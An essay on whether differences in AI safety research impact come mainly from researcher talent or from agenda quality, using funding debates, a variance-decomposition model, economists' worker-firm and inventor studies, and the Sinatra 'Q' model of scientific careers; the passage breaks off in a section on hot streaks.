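# Researcher talent or agenda quality: what drives differences in the impact of AI safety research

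## Two claims about where the value comes from

AI safety research is work meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence, including harm from accidents, misuse and systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Many of the people who do or fund this work believe that a small part of it matters far more than the rest. One explanation is that a few researchers produce most of the value and would do so on almost any problem. Another is that a few lines of research produce most of the value, and any competent person who joined them would contribute. A funder who believes the first explanation looks for exceptional people and lets them choose their problems, while a funder who believes the second looks for promising problems and finds people to work on them.

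A research agenda consists of a problem, an approach to it and a reason to expect the approach to help, and several people can work on it at once. Handing out bed nets has the same structure. The problem is malaria, the approach is a net over the bed, and the reason to expect it to help is that the mosquitoes that carry malaria bite mostly at night. In AI safety, interpretability is one such agenda. Its researchers examine a neural network's internals to try to work out what it is computing, in the hope that a dangerous plan would be visible there.

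The impact of a piece of research is how much it reduces risk from AI. Nobody can observe this directly, because harms that were prevented never appear. Citations, adoption by AI companies and expert ratings are only proxies for it. Impact can also be negative, for instance when a project makes AI systems more capable and no safer.

A quantity is heavy-tailed when a small share of cases accounts for a large share of the total. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, contrasts wealth, which is heavy-tailed, with height, which is not, since no one is as tall as a hundred people combined. In their literature review *How much does performance differ between people?*, Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd (2021) advise against treating heavy-tailedness as a yes-or-no property. They prefer to ask what share of the total the top 1% or 0.1% holds, because two heavy-tailed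 distributions can differ from each other far more than a mildly heavy-tailed one differs from a bell curve.

With these terms the two claims become:

- The researcher claim: a small share of researchers accounts for a large share of total impact, and would still do so if they worked on other agendas.
- The agenda claim: a small share of agendas accounts for a large share of total impact, and would still do so if other competent people worked on them.

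People argue about the second half of each sentence. A list of the most valuable results of the past ten years, with the researcher and agenda named beside each, would look the same whichever claim was true.

Research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, bears on both claims. In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda (2025) describes it as the judgements and intuitions that guide a researcher through the ambiguous decisions of a project, and holds that people can learn it. Taste is a quality of the researcher, but researchers use it partly to choose agendas. If the best researchers are the best because they choose agendas well, then the researcher claim is true even though the value still comes through a few agendas.

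Taste is also hard to measure. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark for language models, tests how closely AI agents anticipate the problems and methods that a research community later chooses. *IdeaTaste* cautions that a good match does not imply good research, and that a proposal that matches nothing may be a valuable direction everyone else passed over.

### Why people run the two claims together

Agendas tend to carry the names of the people or small groups who first set them out. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, surveyed plans for alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. His section headings included "John Wentworth & Natural Abstractions" and "Eric Drexler & AI Services". A reader who admires the researcher will easily give the agenda credit too, and vice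 versa.

One section discusses "Eliciting latent knowledge", a proposal to train one system to report what another knows. Soares has an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt argue for it because Paul Christiano, one of its originators, was on holiday when Soares last tried to understand it. The argument did not depend on Christiano presenting it, but this is only weak evidence that the agenda would progress under a different researcher, since explaining an agenda is much easier than advancing it.

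Sorting makes it even harder to separate the effect of talent from the effect of the agenda. Stronger researchers tend to join agendas that look promising, and the teams behind those agendas can choose from more applicants. Suppose the three most productive people in a field all work on the same agenda. They may be exceptional researchers who would have done as well on another agenda, or the agenda may be so productive that almost anyone working on it would have looked exceptional. The publication record would be the same in either case, so telling them apart requires evidence from researchers who switch agendas or from agendas that are taken over by different researchers.

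The shape of the distribution doesn't identify the cause either. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis studied the victories of Luftwaffe fighter aces, the grants of American biology and computer science faculty, and Olympic medals in swimming and fencing. They begin by observing that heavy-tailed success is common, and that it is unclear when it reflects skill that had a fair chance to accumulate and when it reflects runaway dominance. Multiplication alone can also produce large gaps. If research has five steps whose quality multiplies, a researcher who is twice as good as a colleague at each step ends up with thirty-two times the colleague's result. One of those steps could be the choice of agenda.

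### Four possible fields

The claims can both be true or both be false. Suppose a field has forty researchers, ten on each of four agendas, and someone could measure afterwards how much each person had reduced risk.

- Talent and agendas both concentrated: one agenda works, and two of the ten people on it produce most of what it yields. On a neighbouring agenda two equally gifted people publish elegant results that make no AI system safer.
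- Talent concentrated, agendas not: three researchers on three different agendas account for most of the total. When one of them moves, her results move with her, and the agenda she left sinks to the level of the rest.
- Agendas concentrated, talent not: a single agenda, say a method for detecting lies from a model's internal activity, accounts for most of the total. Its ten people contribute about equally, and the other thirty would have done about as well in their place.
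- Neither concentrated: risk falls by many small steps. Each agenda closes a few gaps, each researcher closes about as many as the next, and forty people do roughly four times as much good as ten.

Mistaking one of these fields for another leads to bad funding and hiring decisions. In the second field, a funder who moves everybody onto a star's agenda gains nothing. In the third, an institute that hires the star away and lets her choose a new topic pays a high price for an ordinary researcher.

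### Differences in hindsight and differences in advance

All four examples rely on measurements made after the results are in. Daniel and Todd call differences measured this way ex-post, and differences that somebody could have predicted ex-ante. In a lottery, the ex-post distribution is extremely heavy-tailed because one ticket wins nearly all the money. But every ticket is worth the same before the draw, and no amount of study helps a buyer choose, so the ex-ante distribution is flat.

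Funders and employers have to choose whom to hire, train and fund before they know which researchers or agendas will matter. Learning that 1% of researchers produced half the value helps a grant-maker only if she can tell from applications who is more likely to end up in that 1%. Similarly, knowing that one of four agendas turned out to matter doesn't help her if all four looked equally promising when she had to choose.

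Hindsight is still useful to her because it puts an upper limit on the differences she could have predicted. Well-calibrated forecasts always vary less than the outcomes they predict, since luck adds variation that no forecast contains. If researchers' impact turns out to differ little, no selection method could have found large differences beforehand. If impact turns out to be heavy-tailed, the differences may or may not have been predictable. The size of the differences seen beforehand also depends on who is predicting, since an experienced reader of proposals may see large gaps where a newcomer sees none.

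The best available evidence on the size of these predictable differences is about scientists. After their review, Daniel and Todd were a little less confident than before that extreme differences that can be predicted in advance are widespread. They still thought it often reasonable to act as if such differences exist in expert work. Part of their reasoning is that someone who sees even a modest chance of a heavy tail should expect some of its consequences, though fewer the smaller the chance. In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Todd says he thinks people often fail to appreciate differences in performance and that others often oversell them.

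Readers of the review raised an objection that is important for AI safety. Success can be a poor measure of the quality of output, especially in winner-take-all markets. Hardly anyone buys the tenth-best economics textbook, even if it is nearly as good as the best, and citations work in a similar way. One reader asked how much a funder loses by backing someone slightly below the top. That person's work is probably not much worse, and the best researcher may well use it. If so, a thousandfold gap in citations could correspond to a small gap in impact.

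### Who holds which view

Ngo once argued something close to this in a public "double crux" with Ben Pace, a member of the team behind the forum LessWrong. In a double crux, both sides look for a question whose answer would change their minds. The two were debating careers in AI policy, not research agendas, but their underlying disagreement was about where impact comes from. Ngo wrote up the debate, and Pace endorsed the wording of the main points as broadly accurate.

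Pace held that since the industrial revolution the impact open to small groups has become much more heavy-tailed, and that people should put real effort into high-variance strategies. He thought AI policy was a poor place to find big wins. He also thought that most projects do nothing at all while a few pull crucial levers, a line that one reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of Ngo's *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*. That claim is about projects, but Pace also expected that talented people could in many cases identify where they could win, so his view is closest to the field in which talent and agendas are both concentrated. The same reader objected that small passionate groups have also often changed the world for the worse, which, if true, makes a high-variance strategy a much less obvious bet.

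The first of Ngo's two replies was that successful people can be replaceable. If Newton hadn't discovered calculus, Leibniz would have, and if Facebook hadn't become the leading social network, MySpace would have. So success can be heavy-tailed while the distribution of impact is much flatter. An originator's impact therefore depends on how long the field would have waited for somebody else to set out the same agenda.

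His second reply used an example from the economist Tyler Cowen. Ray Dalio of the investment firm Bridgewater made billions from one basic insight about real interest rates, and it is not obvious that his judgment was generally better than anyone else's. Ngo concluded that a person who has found a winning idea can achieve great things by exploiting it, and that such achievements are weak evidence of exceptional ability. By the same reasoning, the credit for successful research belongs to the agenda. But he admitted that a small group of people did seem to be having a large influence in reducing existential risk, an exception he could not explain.

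Ngo used to think that the people who worried about AI early had mostly been lucky, as had entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. He now credits them with skill, and thinks that the best thinkers in AI safety are still disproportionately the ones who were there at the start. He has lost interest in recruiting widely and wants outreach to target the very best people. This is a strong form of the researcher claim, because it assumes that somebody can recognise the very best in advance. But being early is a poor test of the claim, because the people who came first also had first choice of problems, so their record fits the agenda claim nearly as well.

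Soares focuses on agendas. He worries about what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI system's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He asks whether each plan would help with that problem if it achieved its own aims. Of roughly fifteen approaches, he counts about three, all supported by MIRI, that address part of the problem, and one or two more that might help if they succeeded wildly. Another two or so could improve safety slightly. Nine or more, in his view, assume the problem away or hope to avoid it. He thinks the share of work that addresses the problem is even smaller when measured in hours, because the large majority of the field works on other things.

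His test rules out agendas but does not show which of the rest will work. He believes that most current agendas contribute little to the central problem, and that nobody can say which of the better ones will succeed. One plan he likes better is natural abstractions, which rests on the hypothesis that very different minds arrive at the same concepts. He does not expect it to succeed. But he would think the odds might be favourable if two hundred people were working on a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas of that quality. He notes that MIRI funds, or offers to fund, nearly every researcher whose novel work passes his test. His ranking and MIRI's grants are therefore not independent evidence.

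Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose proposal for truthful AI was among the plans Soares criticised, replied that he can make out the shape of something but does not clearly see the hard part of the problem. He suspects that people who work on it directly too early will later judge that their work missed the point, so he prefers to work on various things with some bearing on alignment and check back from time to time. He compares this to the "rising sea" of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who liked to raise the general level of understanding until a hard problem could be solved. On this view, many agendas contribute, and it is too early to name the few that matter.

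Other replies to Soares illustrate the difficulty. One commenter wanted ten or a hundred times more resources for formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has certain properties. Another complained that almost nobody discusses his design for an agent that provably would not try to kill everyone. Neither idea appears among the plans that Soares reviewed. Soares accepts that he may be wrong about some of the directions he dismisses, but he thinks it much more likely that one of a hundred people aiming at the hard problem would succeed than that the problem does not exist. Cotton-Barratt raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can yet see the problem well enough to sort agendas by whether they address it.

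## How impact can be divided between researcher and agenda

Suppose someone could measure how much risk each researcher's work on each agenda had removed. A simple way to divide the credit is to treat that impact as a product of four factors: the quality of the researcher, the quality of the agenda, how well the two suit each other, and luck. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log impact = researcher effect + agenda effect + match effect + luck

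The researcher effect is the part of impact that stays with a researcher across agendas, and the agenda effect is the part that stays with an agenda across researchers. The match effect comes from how well a particular researcher suits a particular agenda. For example, a mathematician may do much better proving theorems about idealised agents than running experiments on language models, while an equally good colleague has the opposite strengths. Luck accounts for the rest, such as a company happening to need the result in the month it comes out.

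Research impact is better modeled by multiplying factors such as talent and agenda quality than by adding them, because a failure in one spoils the others. However brilliant a researcher is, she will have no impact if her agenda cannot reduce any risk. Adding the factors would imply that her talent contributes as much on that agenda as on an excellent one.

### Why factors that multiply give a heavy tail

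The sum of many independent factors tends to follow a bell curve. When factors multiply to produce impact, their logarithms add up, so the logarithm of impact tends to follow a bell curve and impact itself tends to follow a lognormal distribution. This distribution has a long upper tail, because adding three to the natural logarithm multiplies impact by about 20, while subtracting three can only bring it close to zero. The more the logarithm varies, the larger the share of total impact that comes from the top few.

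Logarithms also simplify the calculation, because the variance of a sum splits into parts, unlike the variance of a product. But zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the model excludes work that reduced no risk or increased it. It describes only differences among the people and agendas that do some good.

Individual output may not follow a lognormal distribution. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven distributions with 229 samples of output from about 625,000 people, including film directors, athletes and bank tellers. In 75% of the samples, the most likely distribution had an exponential tail, which is thinner than a lognormal's. In a pure exponential distribution, the top 1% hold less than 6% of the total. Joo and colleagues associate exponential tails with people who accumulate output at different steady rates, and lognormals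 with feedback, where past output makes future output grow faster. But they measured how much people produced, and researchers who publish at the same rate can produce papers of very unequal value. In what follows, only the figures for the top 1% and for average impact depend on the lognormal, and the division of the variance works for any distribution.

### The same tail from different causes

If match effects and luck are unrelated to the other parts, the variance of log impact is:

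variance of researcher effects + variance of agenda effects + 2 × covariance of researcher and agenda effects + variance of match effects + variance of luck

The covariance measures sorting, and it is zero when people end up on agendas regardless of how good they are.

If impact in a field is lognormally distributed and the total variance of log impact is 2.25, the standard deviation is 1.5. The top 1% begins 2.326 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale. Its share of all impact is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of 1.5 − 2.326, which is about 20%. Someone just inside the top 1% has roughly 33 times the impact of the median person.

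Very different fields can produce this tail. The table describes three, with match effects set to zero to simplify the arithmetic.

| | World A | World B | Sorted world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of researcher effects | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Variance of agenda effects | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 × covariance | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Variance of luck | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total variance | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
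| Share of impact held by the top 1% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One standard deviation of talent multiplies impact by | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| One standard deviation of agenda quality multiplies impact by | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

A researcher one standard deviation above the mean in talent ranks above about 84% of her colleagues. In World A she has 3.4 times the impact of an average colleague with the same agenda and luck, but in World B she has only 1.6 times the impact. In World B, an average researcher on an agenda one standard deviation above the mean has as much impact as someone in the top 1% for talent on an average agenda.

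The multipliers in the last two rows are more informative than percentages of the variance. *Firm Wage Effects* (Kline, 2024), a review of research on why some employers pay more than others, recommends reporting effects this way because a percentage depends on how noisy the data are. In World A, researcher effects make up 67% of the variance. If the variance of luck were 2 instead of 0.5, they would make up only 40%, but one standard deviation of talent would still multiply impact by 3.4.

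### When strong researchers join strong agendas

In the sorted world, talent and agenda quality matter equally, and the correlation between them is about 0.46. Sorting contributes 0.55 to the variance in impact, 24% of the total, which cannot be credited to either talent or agenda quality. Supporters of either claim can count this share toward the factor they favor and conclude that that factor explains 51% of the variance.

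Comparing individual researchers leads to the same mistake. A researcher one standard deviation above average in talent will, on average, also be on an agenda nearly half a standard deviation above the mean. She will seem to have about 3.1 times the impact of an average researcher, but if she moved to an average agenda, she would have only 2.2 times the impact. Comparing agendas by the output of the people on them would overrate the good agendas by just as much.

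Sorting also increases how much the field achieves. Because talent and agenda quality multiply, a strong researcher gains more from a good agenda, in absolute terms, than a weak researcher does. Average impact in the sorted world is nearly a third higher than if the same people had landed on the same agendas at random, and that extra impact comes from how people and agendas are paired.

Research taste is hard to place in this model. A researcher whose only talent is recognising good agendas does no better than her colleagues on any given agenda, so her researcher effect is zero. All of her success counts as an agenda effect, even though she would probably find another good agenda if her current one stopped producing results.

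### Learning from people who move

Economists met the same difficulty with wages. A firm where everyone earns a lot might pay more for the same work, or it might employ people who would earn a lot anywhere. In *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999) followed more than a million French workers at over five hundred thousand firms and estimated how much of their pay was due to the worker and how much to the firm. They found that differences between workers mattered more than differences between firms. According to Kline, researchers later traced some of the early results to an inaccurate approximation in the calculations, but the method became standard.

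The method relies on people who change employers. Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters (2017), in *Human Capital, Firm Capabilities, and Innovation*, illustrate it with two firms and three inventors. One inventor stays at firm X and has two patents, and another stays at firm Y and has three. The third produces four patents at X, then moves to Y and produces six, so Y must contribute two more patents than X. If X's contribution is set to zero, the inventor who stayed there is credited with two patents and the mover with four. The inventor who stayed at Y is credited with only one, because the firm contributed the other two, so she ranks below the inventor who stayed at X despite having more patents.

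The same steps would separate researcher effects from agenda effects if we replaced firms with agendas and patents with log impact. However, the part of impact that follows a researcher from one agenda to another may not be skill. Kline notes that the part of a wage that follows a worker between firms can include reputation and bargaining ability. A well-known researcher's papers attract attention on any agenda, so a study that used citations as a proxy for impact would count her fame as talent.

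Researchers who switch agendas also have to link the agendas being compared, either directly or through a chain of other agendas. If no such moves connected theoretical work on agents to experiments on language models, career data could not show which of the two was more productive.

The method works if researchers move towards better agendas, but not if they move towards agendas that suit them in particular. If two researchers swap agendas because each finds the other's more congenial, and both do better afterwards, each move makes the new agenda look better than the old one. An economist who averaged the two moves would conclude that the agendas were equal and miss the match effect that produced both gains. One check is whether people who move in one direction gain about as much as people who move in the other direction lose, as they should if agendas have fixed effects.

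The model also assumes that where a person worked in the past does not affect what she earns now. Kline describes two workers of the same age who earn the same wage at the same firm in 2010, leave for different employers, and are both back by 2020. The model predicts that they will again earn the same wage. Kline tested the model's restrictions on wage data and found that they held remarkably well, though not perfectly. They are harder to believe about research. Someone who spends three years on interpretability and then returns to testing models for dangerous abilities may bring back skills she could not have learned elsewhere, in which case part of what looks like her own talent comes from her earlier agenda.

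Most research also has several authors, which makes it hard to say what any one person produced. Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, addresses this by following people as they work in different teams over time. He applies the approach to economists' research and inventors' patents, and allows for complementarity, where one member's value depends on who the others are.

### What goes wrong when few people move

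Suppose the mover would normally have produced five patents at firm Y, and the sixth was luck. Then Y is really worth one patent more than X, and the inventor who stayed at Y is worth two patents, not one. The lucky patent led us to overestimate the firm's contribution and underestimate that of its other inventor.

Errors like this exaggerate the differences between firms and between people. They also hide sorting, because luck that raises the estimate for a firm lowers the estimates for its staff. Economists call this limited mobility bias, and it shrinks as the number of movers at each firm grows. The bias can be large. In Austrian records, the standard method suggests no correlation between the types of workers and the types of firms they work for. *High Wage Workers Work for High Wage Firms* (Borovičková and Shimer, 2019) used a method designed for workers and firms with few observations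 each, and estimated the correlation at between 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation in the sorted world above is also in that range, so an economist who studied that world without correcting for the bias might report no sorting.

One of several corrections Kline reviews repeats the estimate, leaving out one worker's time at one firm each time, and uses the results to measure how much of the apparent variation is noise. It works only if the remaining moves still link the firms, which is a demanding condition for a small field. In a field of forty researchers on four agendas, perhaps half a dozen people would change agendas over several years, and leaving out one of them might cut an agenda off from the rest. So impact probably can't be fully divided between researcher and agenda in most small fields, and the evidence has to come from larger fields or from individual cases.

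### Inventors and their firms

Cabral, Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues (2020), in *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?*, applied the movers method to 37 years of American patents. The data covered more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern's summary of the study, *Why Are Workers at Some Companies More Innovative Than Others?* They estimated that inventors' own abilities were 5 to 10 times as important as their firms' capabilities in explaining differences in inventors' output.

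The 2017 version of the study used a smaller sample and put the ratio between 4 and 5. In it, Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues counted each inventor's successful patent applications in each year. About 30% of the inventors had changed firms. After allowing for features such as a firm's age, size and research spending, fixed differences between inventors explained 23–29% of the variance in output and fixed differences between firms explained 3–5%, so together they explained at most about a third. The same effects make up 58–63% and 8–13% of the variance that the model could explain, which is why percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

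The relative contribution of inventors and firms also varied by technology. Inventors explained nearly 17 times as much of the variance as firms did in computing, but only six times as much in chemicals, drugs and medical instruments, where skills are often tied to particular laboratories and equipment. AI safety research is mostly done on computers, though some requires access to a company's unreleased models, and researchers lose that access when they leave the company.

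For inventors who moved, past output predicted later output less well in the year after the move, and then almost as well as it did for inventors who had stayed. In a short study of people who switch agendas, the temporary disruption of settling in could look like a fault in the new agenda.

Cabral and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that talented inventors joined firms that employed other talented inventors but had weak capabilities of their own. Limited mobility bias could explain part of this, since it makes the correlation between inventor talent and firm capability look more negative than it is. But the 2017 version estimated abilities over ten-year periods that ended before the moves being predicted, so luck just after a move could not have created the pattern.

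These figures don't clearly support the researcher claim, because a firm is not the same as an agenda. A company may run dozens of projects, and several companies may pursue the same idea. An inventor who works on batteries at one firm may continue with batteries at the next. If batteries are a productive subject, she will do well at both, and the method will attribute her success to her own ability. If every inventor kept the same subject for life, all the differences between subjects would appear as differences between inventors. The patent results could therefore come from World B, with agenda effects counted as differences between inventors.

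Liu, Mao and Tian (2023), in *The role of human capital*, come closer to separating the two. They followed about 205,000 inventors at 5,722 firms and measured both the direction and the success of the inventors' work. Inventors were six to eight times as important as firms for the number of patents and how often others cited them. Inventors and firms were about equally important for whether the work explored new territory or built on existing knowledge. After some American states adopted a legal doctrine that kept employees with knowledge of trade secrets from moving to other firms, firms became more important for the direction of the work but not for its success.

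An employer seems to have much more influence over what kind of work people do than over how well they do it. But this does not measure an agenda effect, because a novelty score does not show which problem an inventor chose or whether it was worth solving. Liu and colleagues also checked for match effects and found that they explained little. This makes the patent results more credible, but moving to another agenda may require a person to change more than moving to another company's laboratory does.

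### When agendas are themselves the work of researchers

The model so far takes agendas as given, but someone had to think of each one. If good agendas come from talented people, part of what looks like an agenda effect is the effect of talent exercised earlier, and World B may be a version of World A in which the important work happened before anyone started measuring.

This objection is right about credit. Suppose that half of the variance in agenda quality in World B comes from differences in the originators' skill, and the other half from timing, available tools and luck. Talent then accounts for 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.0 of the total variance of 2.25, while the part of agenda quality that doesn't come from talent accounts for only 0.75. On this count, the agenda claim seems to be wrong.

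But the 0.25 describes differences in talent among everyone now working in the field, while the 0.75 describes differences in talent among the few who started agendas, some of whom may have left. For a new researcher in World B, one standard deviation of her own talent still multiplies her impact by 1.6, and one standard deviation of agenda quality still multiplies it by 3.4, regardless of who deserves the credit for the agenda.

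An originator also makes a different kind of contribution from a follower. Suppose an average researcher on an average agenda produces one unit of impact a year. Someone then sets out a new agenda on which the same researcher would produce 3.4 units, and ten such researchers take it up, each producing 2.4 units a year more than before. If nobody else would have thought of the agenda for another two years, the originator has contributed 10 × 2.4 × 2 = 48 units on top of her own research, as much as an average researcher on an average agenda produces in 48 years. If somebody else would have published it a month later, that contribution falls to 2 units. This example illustrates Ngo's point about Newton and Leibniz.

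A follower who joins for a year produces 2.4 units more than she would have elsewhere, if the agenda has room for her. If she takes a place that an equally good researcher would have filled, and that researcher goes to an average agenda instead, the field gains nothing from her joining.

These contributions cannot be added together. The ten followers' extra 24 units a year would not exist without both the originator and the followers, so the same units are counted in both contributions. There is no single correct way to divide the total between them. A funder or employer can still ask what would change if the originator or a follower did something else, which is all they need to know.

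A funder looking for future originators needs to know how much of the talent behind an agenda is repeatable. If starting good agendas is a stable skill, people who have done it once should do it again more often than others. If their success was mostly timing, their later agendas should be ordinary, as Ngo suspected of investors who had made a fortune from one insight. Testing this requires people who have started at least two agendas, just as the movers method requires people who have worked at two firms. When someone has started only one, a funder can't use her record to separate the effect of her talent from that of her idea.

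## How much of scientific impact follows the individual

If impact follows the individual, scientists whose early papers did well should also do well with their later ones. This is easier to test with papers than with research agendas, because far more scientists have written fifty papers than have started two agendas. Several teams have tested it on thousands of careers, nearly always using citations as a proxy for impact.

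### How unequal careers are

Daniel and Todd collected figures on how unequal results are within different lines of work. The top 1% account for 3% of the total in some and more than 80% in others.

| What was measured | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Founders' equity in companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% |
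| Citations of papers in *Nature*, among scientists with roughly above-average numbers of them | 26% |
| Career citations of physicists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Papers written by the same physicists | 4.0% |
| Output of cooks and others in jobs of medium complexity | 3.7% |
| Output of mail carriers and others in simpler jobs | 3.0% |

The rows describe different groups, so they are only roughly comparable. Highly selected groups, such as scientists who publish in *Nature*, tend to be more unequal than the populations they come from. Daniel and Todd also estimated several of the shares from fitted curves, and the 7.2% comes from simulating a model of physicists' careers.

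Mathematicians call every lognormal distribution heavy-tailed, even when the top 1% hold little of the total. If the variance of the logarithm is 0.1, for example, they hold only 2.2%, a smaller share than the top 1% of mail carriers. A reader with a background in finance raised this objection to the review and wanted to ban the term. The reader welcomed Daniel and Todd's advice to report shares instead, but complained that parts of their summary still relied on the term.

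### The random-impact rule

The physicists in the table come from a 2016 study by Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. The team started with 236,884 people who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, and kept the 2,887 whose publications spanned at least 20 years, who had at least ten papers, and who had never gone more than five years without one. They counted the citations each paper received from other *Physical Review* papers in its first ten years.

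Most of these physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. That timing depended only on how many papers they published at each stage, so it isn't evidence that ability fades. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers and kept the publication dates fixed, the most-cited papers were spread across careers in the same way as before.

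A scientist's highest-impact paper was equally likely to be the first they published, the last or any in between, a pattern Sinatra and colleagues call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had made him retire. Citations to a scientist's papers didn't rise in the lead-up to the best one, and they weren't higher after it. The rule also held in six other disciplines, including biology and economics.

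The rule that a scientist's most cited paper falls at a random place in their sequence of papers is compatible with large differences between scientists and with none at all. It would hold even if every paper's citations were drawn from the same distribution. Sinatra and colleagues tested that possibility with a model in which scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The model could not reproduce the tendency of scientists with one very highly cited paper to have other highly cited papers.

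### A constant for each scientist

They replaced it with a model in which the citations of a paper are the product of two numbers:

citations of a paper = Q × p

Q is fixed for each scientist, and p is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that all scientists share. For someone with many papers, log Q is approximately the average log of their papers' citation counts minus the average of log p, which is 0.92 for these physicists. A physicist whose log citations average 2, so that a typical paper gets about seven citations, has a log Q of 1.08 and therefore a Q of about 2.9.

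Q is calculated from the average logarithm of a scientist's citation counts, so a single hit has little effect on it. If one of a scientist's fifty papers had received 1,000 citations instead of 10, her Q would be only about 10% higher. Three physicists with about a hundred papers each had Qs of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5, and their citation counts differed across their whole records.

Q also seems to stay stable over a scientist's career. Sinatra and colleagues calculated it separately for the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least fifty papers. For 95% of them, the difference was no larger than chance would produce if Q never changed. Q also predicted who would win a Nobel Prize better than total citations or the h-index, which is the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each.

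### Differences between people and between papers

The fitted variance of log Q is 0.21 and that of log p is 0.93. The two are uncorrelated, so under the previous section's formula their variances add up to the variance of a paper's log impact. Differences between people make up 18% of that variance, and differences between papers by the same person make up the other 82%. Raising log Q by one standard deviation multiplies a paper's citations by 1.6, and raising log p by one standard deviation multiplies them by 2.6.

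Luck averages out over a career. The variance of the average of log p over n papers is 0.93 divided by n, so a long record gives a much better estimate of Q than a short one. The table uses this to estimate how much of the field's future impact will come from the scientists a funder ranks highest on their past papers, if everyone goes on to publish equally often.

| Past papers per scientist | Share of the variance in past averages that comes from Q | Share of future impact from the top 1% on past papers |
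|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 53% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 82% | 2.8% |
| 50 | 92% | 3.0% |

The last column would be 1% if past papers carried no information and 3.1% if the funder knew every Q exactly. The top 1% of individual papers, picked in hindsight, collect about 10% of all citations in this model. So most of the inequality among papers can't be predicted even with perfect knowledge of the authors.

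Daniel and Todd describe Q as heavy-tailed and treat science as direct evidence that differences seen in advance can be heavy-tailed too. But Q's top-1% share is 3.1%, which is smaller than the share they report for cooks, so the reader's complaint about the label "heavy-tailed" applies here.

They also conclude that total citations vary between scientists mainly because of Q, but the fitted variances don't support this. Expected total citations are proportional to both Q and the number of papers, and the logarithm of the number of papers has a variance of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for log Q. Prolific scientists also tend to have slightly higher Qs. The top 1%'s 7.2% share of career citations therefore depends more on how much people publish than on how good each paper is. Someone who could foresee both could predict nearly all of it. Q is still more useful for finding exceptional work. In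 Sinatra and colleagues' data, the number of papers a scientist published early on predicted future Nobel laureates barely better than chance.

In practice a funder would know less than the table assumes. Q depends on the citations each paper receives in the ten years after publication, so, as Daniel and Todd point out, estimating it from the first six years of a career means waiting sixteen years. The forecasts are also less reliable than the model implies. When Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from the first 20 papers and predicted the h-index, 71% of scientists ended up within two standard deviations of the prediction, compared with the 95% or so expected if the model were exactly right. Using the first 50 papers raised the share to 81%.

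### Physicists, film directors and hip-hop artists

*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) fitted the same model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science. It measured impact by the number of ratings for films and books, plays for songs, and citations for papers. The model gives each person a Q, which estimates how much they consistently contribute to the impact of their work. Christopher Nolan has the highest Q of any film director, at 1,719. Michael Curtiz directed *Casablanca*, but his Q is only 4.8 because nothing else he made was nearly as popular.

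Luck accounted for 51% to 56% of the variance in each of the 28 fields. It mattered least in classical music and hip-hop and most in astronomy. Theoretical computer science, at 52%, was near the low end of the range. Janosov and colleagues also found that the position of directors, pop musicians and mathematicians in their collaboration networks did not predict when their biggest hit would come.

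Janosov and colleagues estimated luck's share among physicists at 54%, far below the 82% implied by the 2016 variances, although one researcher worked on both studies. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to 20,040 scientists from many disciplines, and its variances of 0.56 for log Q and 1.67 for log p imply a luck share of 75%. Janosov and colleagues stretched every field's impact scores to a common range before fitting, which may explain some of the gap, but they don't discuss the gap. Their supplement also contains fitted values for psychology, which is not among the 28 fields, and those imply a luck share of 73%.

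The three fits agree more closely on how much a higher Q raises a paper's impact. One standard deviation multiplies impact by 1.6 in the 2016 study, by 1.9 for Janosov and colleagues' physicists, and by 2.1 for Liu and colleagues' scientists. In all three, impact varies more among one person's papers than it does between people. Overall, the literature on Q suggests that a scientist one standard deviation above average writes papers with about twice the citations of an average scientist's.

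The papers may not be twice as good. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) accepts that some people consistently make more popular work but argues that their work is not significantly better, because measures of fame and quality hardly correlate. Janosov and colleagues' supplement gives this objection some support. The number of ratings a film receives has a correlation of only 0.15 with its average score from critics, and the number of ratings a book receives has a correlation of 0.02 with its average rating. This seriously weakens the case for treating Q as ability in film and publishing. The objection is harder to assess in science, where there is no critics' score to compare with citations, though physicists at least have a professional reason to cite work they can use.

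### Hot streaks

If Q were constant, a scientist's two best papers would be no more likely to appear back to back than any other two. Liu and colleagues found that they do so 1.57 times as often as chance predicts. Artists and film directors show the same pattern. The effect is clear in the data but small in absolute terms. For scientists with fifty papers, chance would put the best two next to each other in 4% of careers, so the actual figure would be about 6%.

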